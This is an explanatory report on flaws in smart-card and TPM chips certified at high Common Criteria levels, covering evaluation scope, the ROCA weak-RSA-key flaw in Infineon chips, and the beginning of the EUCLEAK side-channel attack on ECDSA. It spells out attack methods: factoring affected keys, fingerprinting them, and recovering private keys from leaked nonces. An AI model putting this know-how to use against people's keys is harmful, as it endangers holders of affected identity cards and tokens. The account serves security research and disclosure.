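# Vulnerabilities and Failures in Products Certified at the Highest Assurance Levels

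## What a high-assurance certificate promises

In security certification, an independent laboratory examines a product against a published standard and a public authority confirms the result. Governments, banks and passport offices rely on it for equipment that they cannot take apart and check themselves. Yet some products that passed the strictest examinations later turned out to contain serious flaws. In the best-known case, ROCA, researchers disclosed in 2017 that certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak encryption keys. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) lists ROCA and two later discoveries, Minerva and TPM-Fail, as flaws that exposed private keys in products with high-assurance certificates.

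A certified product may have such a flaw because the certificate never covered the faulty part, because the requirement was too weak to rule the flaw out, or because the evaluators missed something they were supposed to find. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on these certificates, including the AI researchers who propose that developers release powerful systems only with a checkable proof that the systems meet a safety specification.

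Most of the evidence comes from the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. It dates from 1999 and replaced an American and a European predecessor. More than thirty countries belong to the arrangement for recognising its certificates, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), in which a former evaluator at an American laboratory examines how evaluations go wrong.

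### Who does what in an evaluation

The vendor first decides which part of the product, in which version and configuration, the laboratory will examine. This part is called the target of evaluation. The vendor then writes the security target, a document that sets out the threats to the product, the functions meant to counter them, and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. The laboratory evaluates the product only against this document. If the vendor leaves password checking to a company's central directory server, for example, password checking becomes an assumption and nobody evaluates it. Patel remarks that each such delegation may be reasonable on its own, but that enough of them leave an evaluation hollow.

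The standard limits how vendors can word their security requirements by providing a catalogue of requirements with blanks to fill in. *Mind the Gap*, by Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, uses the entry on full audit logs as an example. The vendor must choose whether the product ignores new events, prevents them, or overwrites the oldest records. All three choices comply, so a device that silently destroys old evidence can meet the requirement just as well as one that stops and raises an error.

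For common classes of product, a shared template known as a protection profile settles many of these choices in advance. Vendors often help write the templates too. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) announces the newest profiles for security chips, which the industry association produced with Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales as sponsors.

The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, and economists have criticised the incentives this creates. The laboratory needs official accreditation and follows a common methodology that breaks each requirement into checks. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2025) describes the evaluation of one Infineon chip. Evaluators from the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik repeated the developer's tests with different parameters and added their own. They inspected the chip's layout in both the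 design data and the finished product, then tried to break in. Janovsky and colleagues note that an evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

BSI was the certification body in that case. A certification body monitors each evaluation so that all laboratories interpret the standard the same way, checks that the outcome is comparable with those of other evaluations, and issues the certificate. The laboratory normally does the testing.

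The public can read the certificate, the certification report and the security target, though vendors often remove sensitive detail from the published security target. The full security target stays confidential, as do the laboratory's evaluation technical report, which records the work behind each verdict, and, for chips, many of the manuals that explain how to use the product safely. The catalogue of attacks that evaluators consult, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*, is also confidential. An outsider can therefore learn that a chip passed its penetration tests, but not exactly which attacks the laboratory tried.

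### Seven levels of rigour

Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. A level expresses how rigorously the laboratory examined the vendor's claims. A product with modest claims can pass a very thorough examination of them, so the level does not measure how secure the product is, though people often assume it does.

| Level | Official name | Main addition | Attacker the laboratory must consider |
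|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification | Basic; search for publicly known flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and the developer's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller testing; controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Access to the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
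| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal specification and high-level design; confirmation of all developer tests | High |

EAL4 is roughly the highest level a product can reach if its makers did not design it with evaluation in mind. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that can be analyzed mathematically. A new edition of this part of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the seven levels and lists only revised terminology and corrected mistakes as its main changes.

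A formal description uses notation with a mathematically defined meaning, so that one can prove statements about it. A semi-formal description, such as a standard software diagram, uses fixed symbols but lacks this mathematical basis. At EAL6, the vendor must supply a formal model of the product's security policy, which might define what counts as a secure state. At EAL7, the vendor must also supply a formal specification of the product's functions, a formal high-level design, and proofs that these descriptions agree with one another.

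The formal proofs cover only descriptions of the product that are more abstract than its code. Beckert and colleagues point out that no level requires a formal proof that the program conforms to its specification, and the 2022 list of EAL7 components still includes no proof about code. Evaluators do receive the "implementation representation", which for software is the source code. CCMB's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) quotes the standard's description of it as the "least abstract representation" of the security functions, the one from which the developer builds the product. Evaluators study it and test the product, and at EAL6 and EAL7 the developer must map all of it to the design. But people reading source code can miss errors that a proof would have exposed.

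An older example is the Mondex electronic purse, a smart card that stored money. It was certified at the top level of the European scheme that preceded Common Criteria, comparable to EAL7. Its specifications were written in Z, a mathematical notation, and its developers did the proofs by hand, but nobody verified the program on the card. Other researchers, Schmitt and Tonin, later wrote their own implementation of the Mondex protocol and proved it correct, outside any certification.

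The common methodology does not fully cover the highest assurance levels. EURO-MILS's *Technical Analysis of Available Assurance Techniques*, from a European research project, examined version 3.1 of the standard and concluded that the methodology was enough for EAL5, that EAL6 needed additional guidance, and that a gap remained for EAL7. In 2025, Germany's BSI still supplemented the common methodology with its own advice above EAL5.

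### How strong an attacker, and why "highest level" is ambiguous

The last column of the table comes from AVA_VAN, a separate scale within the standard that runs from 1 to 5 and governs the search for vulnerabilities. At AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, the laboratory must consider an attacker with basic "attack potential", and each level from AVA_VAN.3 on assumes a stronger one. Attack potential is the effort an attack requires, measured by time, expertise, equipment, access to the product and inside knowledge of it. At AVA_VAN.5, the product must resist attackers with high attack potential. EAL6 and EAL7 both include AVA_VAN.5, so moving from EAL6 to EAL7 adds formal analysis and testing but does not assume a stronger attacker.

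Vendors can also raise one component without raising the whole level. A plus sign marks such additions but doesn't show how large they are. A trusted platform module (TPM), the security chip that holds keys in a computer, may be certified at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4, which means that evaluators assumed the same attacker as at EAL5. A secure element, the tamper-resistant chip in a bank card or passport, may be certified at EAL5+ or EAL6+ with AVA_VAN.5. Beckert and colleagues describe software for running programs on smart cards that was certified at EAL4+ although its developers had applied every formal method that EAL7 requires.

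A single certificate can contain two assurance levels. BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) gives an Infineon chip EAL5 with ten additions for the product as a whole and EAL6 with one addition for part of its security functions. With the ten additions, the whole chip is labelled "EAL5+" but has every EAL6 component in the standard's table except the formal model of the security policy.

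The United States no longer awards EALs. Its scheme evaluates every product in a category against exactly the requirements of the same protection profile. "Certified at the highest level" can therefore mean EAL7, which few products attempt, AVA_VAN.5, or the highest grade usual for a class of product. In March 2010, three hardware devices and no software products had reached EAL6 or above, according to Beckert and colleagues. Ordinary commercial security chips can now reach that grade.

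### Cards that build on certified chips

A bank card or passport combines the work of several companies. One makes the chip and often its cryptographic library, and another writes the operating system and the application. Under composite certification, the evaluators of the finished product don't have to evaluate everything again. They build on a report written for this purpose by the laboratory that evaluated the chip. They check that the product's software follows the chip maker's security instructions and that the combination introduces no new vulnerabilities.

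The card inherits the chip's assurance only under certain conditions. For its 2025 chip, BSI reports that no attack of high potential succeeded, provided that the software on top applies all the measures the developer requires. A flaw in the library also passes to every card that uses the affected function, however careful the card's own evaluators were. Tracing those cards is laborious, which is one reason Janovsky and colleagues built a tool that maps the references between certificates.

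Many of the same products are also validated under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that performs encryption and keeps the keys. The standard itself, rather than a vendor's security target, sets the requirements, and it has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms in a correctly working module. Level 2 also requires that tampering leave evidence. Level 3 adds stronger physical protection and authentication of individual users, and level 4 adds protection against attacks that use abnormal voltage or temperature. As with the Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory tests the product and a government programme reviews the testing.

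### Reading one certificate

On 17 February 2026, BSI certified an Infineon security controller for smart cards. The one-page certificate, *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026), identifies the product as "IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11, R11, M11 with optional Crypto Suite". The name has to be exact because the certificate applies to this version in its evaluated configuration. The accompanying report specifies the exact firmware and library versions. If Infineon changes the firmware or the library, it must apply to have the certificate extended.

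The certificate lists Infineon as the holder and TÜV Informationstechnik as the evaluation facility. The assurance level is "EUCC High", a grade in the European Union's scheme for Common Criteria certificates, with AVA_VAN.5. The assurance package is EAL6 with two additions, one for handling flaws after release and one for testing. The protection profile dates from January 2014. Beside the logo of the worldwide recognition arrangement, BSI states that the other signatories recognise the result only for components up to EAL2 and for flaw handling. The arrangement therefore does not oblige an authority outside Europe to accept the parts that make this an EAL6 certificate.

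The certificate expires on 16 February 2031. BSI states at the foot of the page that the certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty of the product.

BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026) states that the evaluators found the chip resistant to attackers with high attack potential "in the intended environment". That environment depends on other companies: the developer of the card's software must treat keys appropriately, and the company that assembles the card has duties concerning delivery and the loading of software. BSI confirms the assurance only as of the day of issue and recommends regular reassessment, for instance every year, where others build on the result.

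BSI did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, citing the German law on its duties. It does warn in its table that RSA, the widely used public-key method, falls short of a 120-bit security level with keys under 2,800 bits. The library does not compute the message digest needed for RSA signatures, so whoever writes the card's software has to add that step. The chip uses the same algorithm to generate the secret prime numbers behind an RSA key at all lengths, but the algorithm follows a US standard only at or above a certain length and is classed as "proprietary" below it.

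BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), on the chip with two levels, contains similar qualifications. The chip comes with an optional Infineon "Toolbox" library that is not part of the evaluated security functions. The RSA library works with keys of up to 4,224 bits, but the evaluation covered RSA encryption only up to 2,112 bits. One method of generating RSA keys is again Infineon's own. BSI notes that the resulting keys meet published standards, but the sections it cites describe what an RSA key consists of. A key can have the right components and still be easy to guess, as keys on ROCA-affected cards were.

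None of this is hidden, and most of it is sensible. A chip maker, for example, cannot vouch for software that someone else will write. But a buyer who sees only "EAL6+" would not know any of this.

### Three explanations and how to test for them

When researchers find a flaw in a certified product, the first thing to check is the security target. If the flaw lay in something that the certificate excluded or assumed away, the explanation is a scope limit. For example, a bug in an operating system that another company writes for an Infineon chip is outside the chip's target of evaluation. The scope also limits which security properties and attackers the evaluation covers. An attack of high potential on a TPM certified with AVA_VAN.4 may target a part that the laboratory examined closely, but still exceed the attack potential that the laboratory had to consider.

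A specification gap exists when a product meets its written requirement but the requirement does not ensure the security people wanted. The test is whether the written requirement forbade the flaw. The audit log that overwrites its oldest records is a small example. An intruder could flood it with harmless events until the traces of the break-in are gone, and the device would still fully comply with its requirement.

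Evaluation weakness means that the requirement covered the flaw but the evaluators missed it. How far the laboratory is to blame depends on whether a competent evaluator could have found the flaw with the methods of the time. Patel gives an example of a flaw that routine testing should catch. A vendor states that its device rejects invalid digital certificates, but the device accepts a broken certificate chain that the evaluator built as a test. If such a device reached the market with a Common Criteria certificate, the laboratory would have little excuse.

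More than one explanation can apply to the same flaw. Suppose a protection profile for login tokens lets vendors assume that the computer limits the number of password guesses, but many computers don't. An attacker who guesses the password exploits a function outside the target of evaluation, so the flaw is a scope limit. It is also a specification gap, because the profile contains a poor assumption. A flaw can also fall outside all three explanations, if the requirement forbade it but nobody yet knew a method that would have revealed it. BSI allows for this when it says that it limits the life of certificates because attack methods evolve.

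Anyone can use the published security target to settle most questions about scope and many about the wording of requirements. It is much harder to establish whether the evaluators should have found a flaw, because the record of what they tried is confidential. Outsiders usually have to argue from research already published at the time of the evaluation.

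## How RSA keys from certified Infineon chips could be factored

ROCA ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack") is a flaw in the RSA key generation function of a software library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that anyone with a public key generated by the library could compute the private key, at two of the most widely used key lengths. The attacker did not need to touch the card or measure its power use, and the chip's random number generator worked properly. The chips do not let anyone read out the library's code, so the researchers generated large numbers of keys on Infineon cards, exported them, and worked out from the keys alone how the library must have made them.

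### Making an RSA key

An RSA key is built from two large secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. The device also picks a public exponent e and computes a private exponent d so that e·d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who learns p can divide N by it to get q, compute d, and then sign documents in the owner's name and read messages meant for the owner. The key's security therefore depends on how hard it is to factor N into p and q. In 2017, the largest N factored by general methods had 768 bits, and the most common keys had 2,048.

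Finding the primes is the slow part. Usually, the device draws a random number half as long as N, tests whether it is prime, and tries again if it isn't. Only about one in 700 numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, and a smart card's small processor takes a long time to run the tests. Designers can speed this up by assembling candidates from smaller random parts, so that fewer candidates fail. Nemec and colleagues mention two other reasons for building primes this way. The primes can be made to resist certain special factoring methods, and FIPS 140-2 certification requires p − 1 and p + 1 each to have a factor of at least 101 bits.

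### The shortcut in Infineon's library

A large number divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 cannot be prime, so there is no point in testing it. The product of these four primes is 210. Of the 210 possible remainders on division by 210, only 48 share no factor with 210, and every prime above 7 leaves one of those 48. A generator that picks one of these 48 remainders and adds a random multiple of 210 produces candidates more than four times as likely to be prime as numbers chosen at random.

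Infineon's library used the same idea with a far larger product, but it chose the remainders in an unusual way. Every prime it generated has the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first n primes, "mod M" means the remainder after division by M, and k and a are secret random numbers. M is the same for all keys of a given length. The number 65537 is also the usual public exponent in RSA, but it serves a different purpose here. It is a prime that does not divide M, so its powers share no prime factor with M, and none of the first n primes can divide a candidate, as intended. However, the powers reach only a few of the permitted remainders.

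When M is 210, the number 65537 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by M. The successive powers of 17 leave 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173 and 1, after which the sequence repeats. These are only 12 of the 48 remainders that a prime larger than 7 can leave. The prime 431 leaves 11, which is not on the list, so a generator with this M could never produce it.

At real key sizes the loss is much greater. For a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, and M is the product of the first 39 primes (2 through 167). M has 219 bits, which leaves 37 bits for k, and the exponent a adds another 62. A prime that should have been drawn from roughly 2^256 numbers therefore has about 99 bits of randomness. For a 2,048-bit key, the sizes that Nemec and colleagues report imply about 309 bits of randomness in a 1,024-bit prime.

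The keys were breakable because the attacker knew the form of the primes. The lost randomness would not have broken them by itself, since nobody can search through 2^99 candidates, let alone 2^309.

Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published a very similar method for smart cards in 2006, and Nemec and colleagues noticed the resemblance. In the published method, the card draws the remainder at random, whereas Infineon's library always used powers of the same constant. Drawing at random would allow all 48 remainders in the miniature example. The published method loses about half a bit of randomness, and the ROCA attack does not work on it.

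### Recognising a weak key from its public half

Multiplying two primes of this form adds their exponents, so N and 65537^(a+b) leave the same remainder when divided by M, where b is the exponent used for q. Anyone can check that N is a power of 65537 modulo M without knowing p or q.

The miniature generator could produce p = 210 + 17 = 227 and q = 210 + 83 = 293. In the list above, 17 is the first power and 83 is the third. The modulus N = pq is 66,511, which leaves remainder 151 on division by 210, and 151 is the fourth power. An unaffected key's N would also leave one of the 12 listed remainders one time in four, so passing the test with M = 210 is weak evidence that a key is affected. With the M used for 512-bit keys, the chance that an unaffected key passes is about 1 in 2^154.

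The test looks for the exponent to which 65537 must be raised to match N. This exponent is called a discrete logarithm, and it is usually so hard to compute that other encryption methods depend on it. Here it is easy because M is a product of small primes. The standard Pohlig–Hellman algorithm splits the search into many small ones, and for 512-bit keys none of these involves more than 83 possibilities. The check takes microseconds on a laptop. Nemec and colleagues found that it identified all 3 million keys they tested from the library and wrongly flagged none of a million keys from OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library.

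Long division is enough to find a cruder trace of the library's method. 65537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, and its powers alternate between remainders of 10 and 1. Every prime from the library, and every N, therefore leaves either 1 or 10, whereas an ordinary prime can leave anything from 1 to 10. An earlier survey of keys from many cards and programs had found biases of this sort, which led the researchers to look more closely at Infineon's keys.

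### From the form of the primes to the private key

Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that someone who knows half the bits of one prime can compute the rest efficiently. Nemec and colleagues adapted his method to the case where the attacker knows the remainder when p is divided by M. If the attacker has guessed a correctly, the only unknown is k, which is small.

To find k, the attacker writes down an expression that is divisible by p when k has the right value. The attacker can't solve this directly because p is unknown, but can add multiples of many such expressions together to get another that is also divisible by p at the right k. The attacker uses an algorithm called LLL to find a combination with coefficients so small that its value at the right k must be less than p. Since that value is also a multiple of p, it must be zero. This gives an ordinary equation that standard methods can solve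 for k, from which the attacker computes p.

The attacker still has to guess the exponent a, which has up to 2^255 possible values for a 2,048-bit key. The new step in 2017 was to notice that M is larger than the attack requires. Coppersmith's method needs a known part about a quarter as long as N, which is 512 bits here, and M supplies 971. The attacker can therefore leave some primes out of M and work with a smaller product, M′. The key's primes still have the same form with M′ in place of M, though with a different k and a, and 65537 has far fewer distinct powers modulo M′. In the miniature example, leaving out the 7 reduces 210 to 30. The only powers of 65537 modulo 30 are 17, 19, 23 and 1, so the attacker has to try four values of a instead of twelve.

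For 2,048-bit keys, the researchers found a 553-bit M′ that cut the work to about 2^34 guesses, each taking a fifth of a second. They needed to search for a good M′ only once for each key length. Finding either prime is enough, which halves the number of guesses.

### What an attack costs

Nemec and colleagues estimated that factoring takes, in the worst case, under 3 CPU-months for a 1,024-bit key and 100 CPU-years for a 2,048-bit key. A CPU-year is one processor core working for a year. The paper's more detailed measurements, made on one core of a 2014 server processor, are somewhat higher. On average, an attacker needs half the worst-case time.

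| Key length | Size of M | Size of M′ | Guesses at worst | Time per guess | Worst case on one core | Worst case on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 219 bits | 141 bits | 2^19 | 12 milliseconds | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 475 bits | 285 bits | 2^29 | 15 milliseconds | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 971 bits | 553 bits | 2^34 | 0.2 seconds | 141 years | $40,305 |
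| 3,072 bits | 971 bits | 784 bits | 2^99 | 19 minutes | 2.8 × 10^25 years | out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 1,962 bits | 1,098 bits | 2^55 | 1.1 seconds | 1.3 billion years | out of reach |

The hundred CPU-years of work can be spread over as many machines as the attacker can pay for, because the guesses are independent of one another. Infineon calculated that 600 processors would need about a month to factor an average 2,048-bit key. That is too expensive for mass surveillance, but affordable for an attacker who wants to forge a particular person's signature.

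The researchers factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1,024 bits. They did not try random 2,048-bit keys, because a single unlucky choice could have taken a century of computing time. Instead, they generated 137,000 keys of that length on an affected card, used the exported primes to work out how soon the search would find each key's factors, and attacked the 24 easiest. Each attack finished within a week. The total time for a typical 2,048-bit key is therefore an extrapolation, but the attack consists of repeating one step of known duration.

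A longer key is not always safer. A 1,280-bit key from the library is harder to factor than a 2,048-bit one, and the table shows that 3,072-bit keys are far harder to factor than 4,096-bit ones. This is because M grows in jumps. The library built M from the first 71 primes for keys of 992 to 1,952 bits, the first 126 for keys of 1,984 to 3,936 bits, and the first 225 above that. Just after a jump, M is much longer than Coppersmith's method requires, and the attacker can discard most of it. Towards the end of each range, the surplus disappears. At 3,936 bits, the attack needs 984 known bits and M has only 971, so it fails.

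### Where the weak keys turned up

The quick test let the researchers search every collection of public keys they could obtain. Estonia was the most informative source because it ran a public service for looking up the keys on its citizens' identity cards. Estonians used these cards to file tax forms, run companies and vote. In a random sample of 130,152 citizens, the researchers found 71,417 weak keys, or 54.87%. All 4,414 sampled e-residents, foreigners to whom Estonia issues a digital identity, had weak keys, but none of the 30,471 sampled mobile-phone identities did.

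Nemec and colleagues also examined 41 laptop models with TPMs from six manufacturers and counted 10 as vulnerable. The Infineon chips in machines introduced before 2013 produced normal keys, and all those in later machines produced weak ones. By factoring one of the TPM's keys, a thief could decrypt a stolen laptop's disk even if the owner had protected it with the TPM and a PIN, though the team did not carry out this attack. They also warned that an attacker who factored a TPM's endorsement key, which proves that the chip is genuine, could impersonate the chip. But according to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the company creates endorsement keys during production with a slower method that does not have the flaw.

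The numbers were small elsewhere. Among the keys people had published for encrypting email with PGP, 2,892 came from the library, and about a third of these had lengths the attack could handle. Many belonged to owners of the YubiKey 4, a login token. Its vendor had advised users to generate keys on a computer and copy them to the token so that they would have a backup, which also happened to protect those who did so from the flaw. On the software platform GitHub, the researchers found 447 weak keys among 4.7 million, some of which gave access to very popular projects. They found only 15 weak keys in more than 100 million website certificates, nearly all connected with industrial control systems, and none in thirteen European payment cards, six of which had Infineon chips.

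The samples don't show how many devices were affected overall, because owners of passports and bank cards seldom publish their keys. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) report about 760,000 confirmed weak keys in *ROCA*, their public notice of the flaw, and consider it possible that the total is a hundred or a thousand times higher. Their paper estimates more cautiously that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

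The team found the flaw at the end of January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months before disclosing it publicly. They announced it on 16 October and released the full method two weeks later. Manufacturers could update TPMs with new firmware. Many smart cards store the library in read-only memory, so their owners had to import keys generated elsewhere, switch to another kind of cryptography or replace the card. Estonia suspended the certificates on the affected cards in early November 2017 and had holders renew them with elliptic-curve keys. The researchers had found no weakness in how the same chips generated elliptic-curve keys.

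### What BSI had certified

Nemec and colleagues describe the affected devices as certified at EAL5+ and under FIPS 140-2, but the chip whose certification report they cite had a higher Common Criteria level. BSI (2012) certified that chip, the Infineon controller M7892 B11, at EAL6 with one added requirement for handling flaws after release. The certificate included AVA_VAN.5 and listed version 1.02.013 of the optional RSA library, which the researchers identify as the likely source of the weak keys. BSI (2015) certified the same chip and library again at the same level. Passport, health insurance and tachograph cards then relied on that certificate.

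The TPMs had a lower grade, which Infineon gives as "EAL4 (moderate)". "Moderate" probably refers to the strength of the attacker. If so, this is an EAL4+ certificate, since plain EAL4 assumes a weaker attacker. A cryptographic module built on the M7892 B11 also passed the American FIPS 140-2 standard at level 3 in September 2015, according to a record reproduced by Cryptsoft. The record covers RSA but doesn't show whether the module used Infineon's library or the module maker's own code.

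BSI certified the chip again on 5 September 2017, seven months after the researchers had told Infineon about the flaw and six weeks before it became public. BSI (2017) gave the chip, with version 1.02.013 of the RSA library, the same rating as before, EAL6 with AVA_VAN.5, and again reported that it resisted attackers with high attack potential. The evaluators concentrated on a newly added library for other kinds of encryption and on "adjustments regarding crypto security functionality". Infineon had revised the library's manual and the security guidelines in June, and may have dealt with the flaw there by telling card developers not to use the function, but BSI did not mention the problem in its discussion of the results.

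BSI (2018) issued the next certificate in January, with a new version of the library, 2.07.003, alongside the old one. BSI (2020) and BSI (2024) still list the old version, 1.02.013, as an option for the chip. Infineon points out that the library's encryption and signature functions are sound, so a card that imports its keys from elsewhere can use the old version safely. But a buyer cannot tell from the certificate's title that the old version's key generation function produces keys that others can break.

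### Whether the evaluation covered the strength of the keys

Infineon says nobody knew of a problem. The company traced the foundations of its shortcut, which it called "Fast Prime", to 2000 and began using it about ten years later, after what it describes as thorough reviews. According to Infineon, BSI certified the function as part of the library, and the certification processes revealed no mathematical weakness. Card developers could also choose a slower method without the shortcut.

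BSI's reports show that the search for such a weakness was limited. BSI states in its 2012 report that the vulnerability assessment did not rate cryptographic algorithms "and their implementation" where these are suitable for encryption and decryption. It cites the same law as in its 2026 report and applies the exclusion to the chip's whole "Cryptographic Support" function, which includes the RSA library. BSI repeats this in its 2017 report and adds that the strength of the algorithms "was not rated".

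The law still allowed BSI to comment on key generation when there was a reason to. The 2018 report has the same exclusion, but BSI added a rating for RSA key generation in the new library, putting the security level above 100 bits for keys of 1,976 to 4,096 bits. The rating does not cover the old version, and BSI declined to vouch for the strength of one other prime-generating function in the new one.

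It is less clear whether Infineon had formally claimed RSA key generation as a security function. BSI's 2012 description of the libraries mentions key generation for elliptic curves but describes the RSA library only as an interface to "RSA cryptography". The evaluation covered RSA operations with keys of 1,024 bits or more. sec-certs' *Infineon Security Controller M7892 B11*, a database entry compiled by software, lists the terms that occur in the 2015 security target, including FCS_CKM.1, the standard's requirement for generating cryptographic keys. The term could refer to the elliptic-curve keys alone, or appear only because another requirement depends on it. Infineon's *M7892 B11 Security Target Lite*, the public version of a later security target, has a section on RSA under cryptographic support. Together with Infineon's statement that BSI had certified the function, this evidence makes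 it likely but not certain that RSA key generation was a claimed function.

### The complaint about secrecy

Nemec and colleagues argue that certification rewards manufacturers for keeping designs secret. In the calculation of attack potential, a product earns extra points if attackers would have trouble obtaining its implementation, because an attack that requires inside knowledge counts as harder. Secrecy may keep some attackers from finding a flaw, but it also delays discovery by honest researchers, and manufacturers ship many more faulty devices in the meantime. The team wanted certification bodies to favour open designs instead.

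ROCA supports the complaint about delay. The library was in use by 2012, and the flaw came to light in 2017. Even companies that built certified cards on the chip received the library only as compiled code. Had Infineon published the formula, any cryptographer who knew Joye and Paillier's paper could have compared the two and asked why the constant was fixed. Secrecy also gave no protection, since the researchers reconstructed the formula from keys that any card owner could generate.

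The design's secrecy does not explain why the evaluators did not report the flaw, because the laboratory had the source code. A more open design would have helped because more people would have examined it, including people who would have looked for different problems. The researchers also suggested having two or more independent implementations contribute to each key, so that a mistake in one would not compromise the key. They acknowledged that this would require changes to existing protocols.

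### Which explanations fit

The flaw was in the RSA library, which was part of the target of evaluation. However, BSI had excluded the strength of the cryptography from the evaluation, so ROCA counts at least partly as a scope limit. Of the three explanations, this one has the best documentary support, because BSI published the exclusion five years before the flaw was discovered. The exclusion is still awkward, because people buy such a chip mainly for keys that nobody else can work out. BSI also states in the same 2012 report that the penetration testers considered all security functions, including cryptographic support.

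A gap in the specification is also a likely cause. In *Attacks against RSA and its Implementations*, a talk given during the Estonian crisis, Ansper and Buldas (2017) explained the failure by saying that certification establishes only that certain functions follow their specification, not that a product is secure against known and unknown threats. The terms extracted from the 2015 security target include PKCS #1, the main RSA standard, which does not prescribe how to choose the primes. If Infineon's claim about key generation referred only to that standard, the weak keys fully complied with it. Other standards are stricter. For example, the US standard for digital signatures requires primes to be generated with a large amount of randomness, as Nemec and colleagues note.

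The evidence is mixed on whether the evaluation was weak. Ansper and Buldas say that nobody knew of any weakness in fast prime generation at the time of certification, and the decisive trick of shrinking M was new in 2017. An evaluator who calculated that each prime of a 2,048-bit key still had 309 bits of randomness could reasonably have concluded that nobody would guess it. If so, the flaw was partly beyond the methods of the time.

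The laboratory could have found the bias with methods available in 2012, even if it could not have foreseen how little computation the new attack would need. Coppersmith's method was already 16 years old when BSI issued the 2012 certificate, and researchers used it in 2013 to break keys from certified Taiwanese identity cards that had a different flaw. The formula for the primes was in the source code, and counting the remainders that powers of 65537 can produce is a short calculation. Even without the code, an evaluator who generated 20 keys on a sample chip and divided the 40 primes by 11 would have seen only the remainders 1 and 10. With ordinary primes, the odds against that are about 10^28 to 1.

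Whether this was the laboratory's failure depends on how the requirement was worded and what the evaluators wrote about the prime generator in their confidential technical report. They may never have examined the generator's randomness because BSI did not rate cryptographic strength, or they may have seen the bias and judged it harmless.

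## Keys leaked by certified chips through timing and emissions

Unlike ROCA, which required only a public key, other attacks require the chip itself. A secure element has to withstand these as well, because attackers can easily get hold of one. A thief with a stolen bank card, a colleague who borrows a login token over lunch, or the owner of a prepaid travel card who wants to change its balance can take the device to a laboratory.

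An attacker with the chip on a test bench can measure its power use, electromagnetic field and computation time. All three can vary with the numbers being processed, so these side channels can carry information about a secret number. Designers can write constant-time code, which takes equally long whatever the input. They can also mask the secret by combining it with a fresh random number, so that the chip never computes on the secret itself. Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, lists "Crypto does not leak", marked with an asterisk, among the promises that come with the usual protection profiles for chips.

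Infineon's chips had been leaking for about 14 years when *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described the flaw. Roche, of the French testing company NinjaLab, extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5 login token by recording the emissions of its Infineon chip.

### Why one leaked number gives away the key

The YubiKey proves its identity by signing a challenge with ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. The device holds a private key d. For each signature it draws a new random number k, uses k to compute a number r from the curve, and then computes

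s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here h is a digest of the message and n is a fixed public number. The inverse k⁻¹ is the number that leaves remainder 1 when multiplied by k and divided by n. The signature consists of r and s. An observer therefore knows everything in the equation except k and d, and anyone who learns k can solve for the private key:

d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod n

A small example shows how little work it takes to recover the private key d from a known k. Let n = 23, d = 7, h = 4 and k = 5, and suppose the curve gives r = 9. Modulo 23, the inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1. The signer computes h + r·d = 67 ≡ 21, then s = 14 × 21 = 294 ≡ 18. An attacker who knows that k was 5 computes 5 × 18 − 4 = 86 ≡ 17, then multiplies by 18, the inverse of r, to get 17 × 18 = 306 ≡ 7, the private key.

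The attacker needs only a few bits of k from each of several signatures, because the lattice algorithm used in the ROCA attack can combine them. In a talk on these attacks, Roche (2025) called ECDSA "certainly the most fragile" cryptographic method against side channels, but added that sound and efficient countermeasures exist.

### How Infineon's code leaked k

Infineon's library computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides n by k, then k by the remainder, then that remainder by the next, until the remainder is zero. With n = 23 and k = 5, this takes four divisions, with quotients 4, 1, 1 and 2. With k = 11 it takes two, so someone who timed the computation precisely enough could tell the two values apart.

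The quotients 4, 1, 1, 2 give the fraction 4 + 1/(1 + 1/(1 + 1/2)), which equals 23/5. Since 23 is public, anyone who knows the quotients can recover the 5.

Infineon had foreseen some danger here and masked k. The chip picked a random number m, inverted m·k instead of k, and multiplied the result by m to get k⁻¹. In the example, m = 3 turns 5 into 15. The inverse of 15 is 20, and 3 × 20 = 60 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 23, which is the inverse of 5. An observer of the division sees only traces of 15, not of 5. If m could have been any number below n, 15 would have been consistent with every possible k and useless to an attacker.

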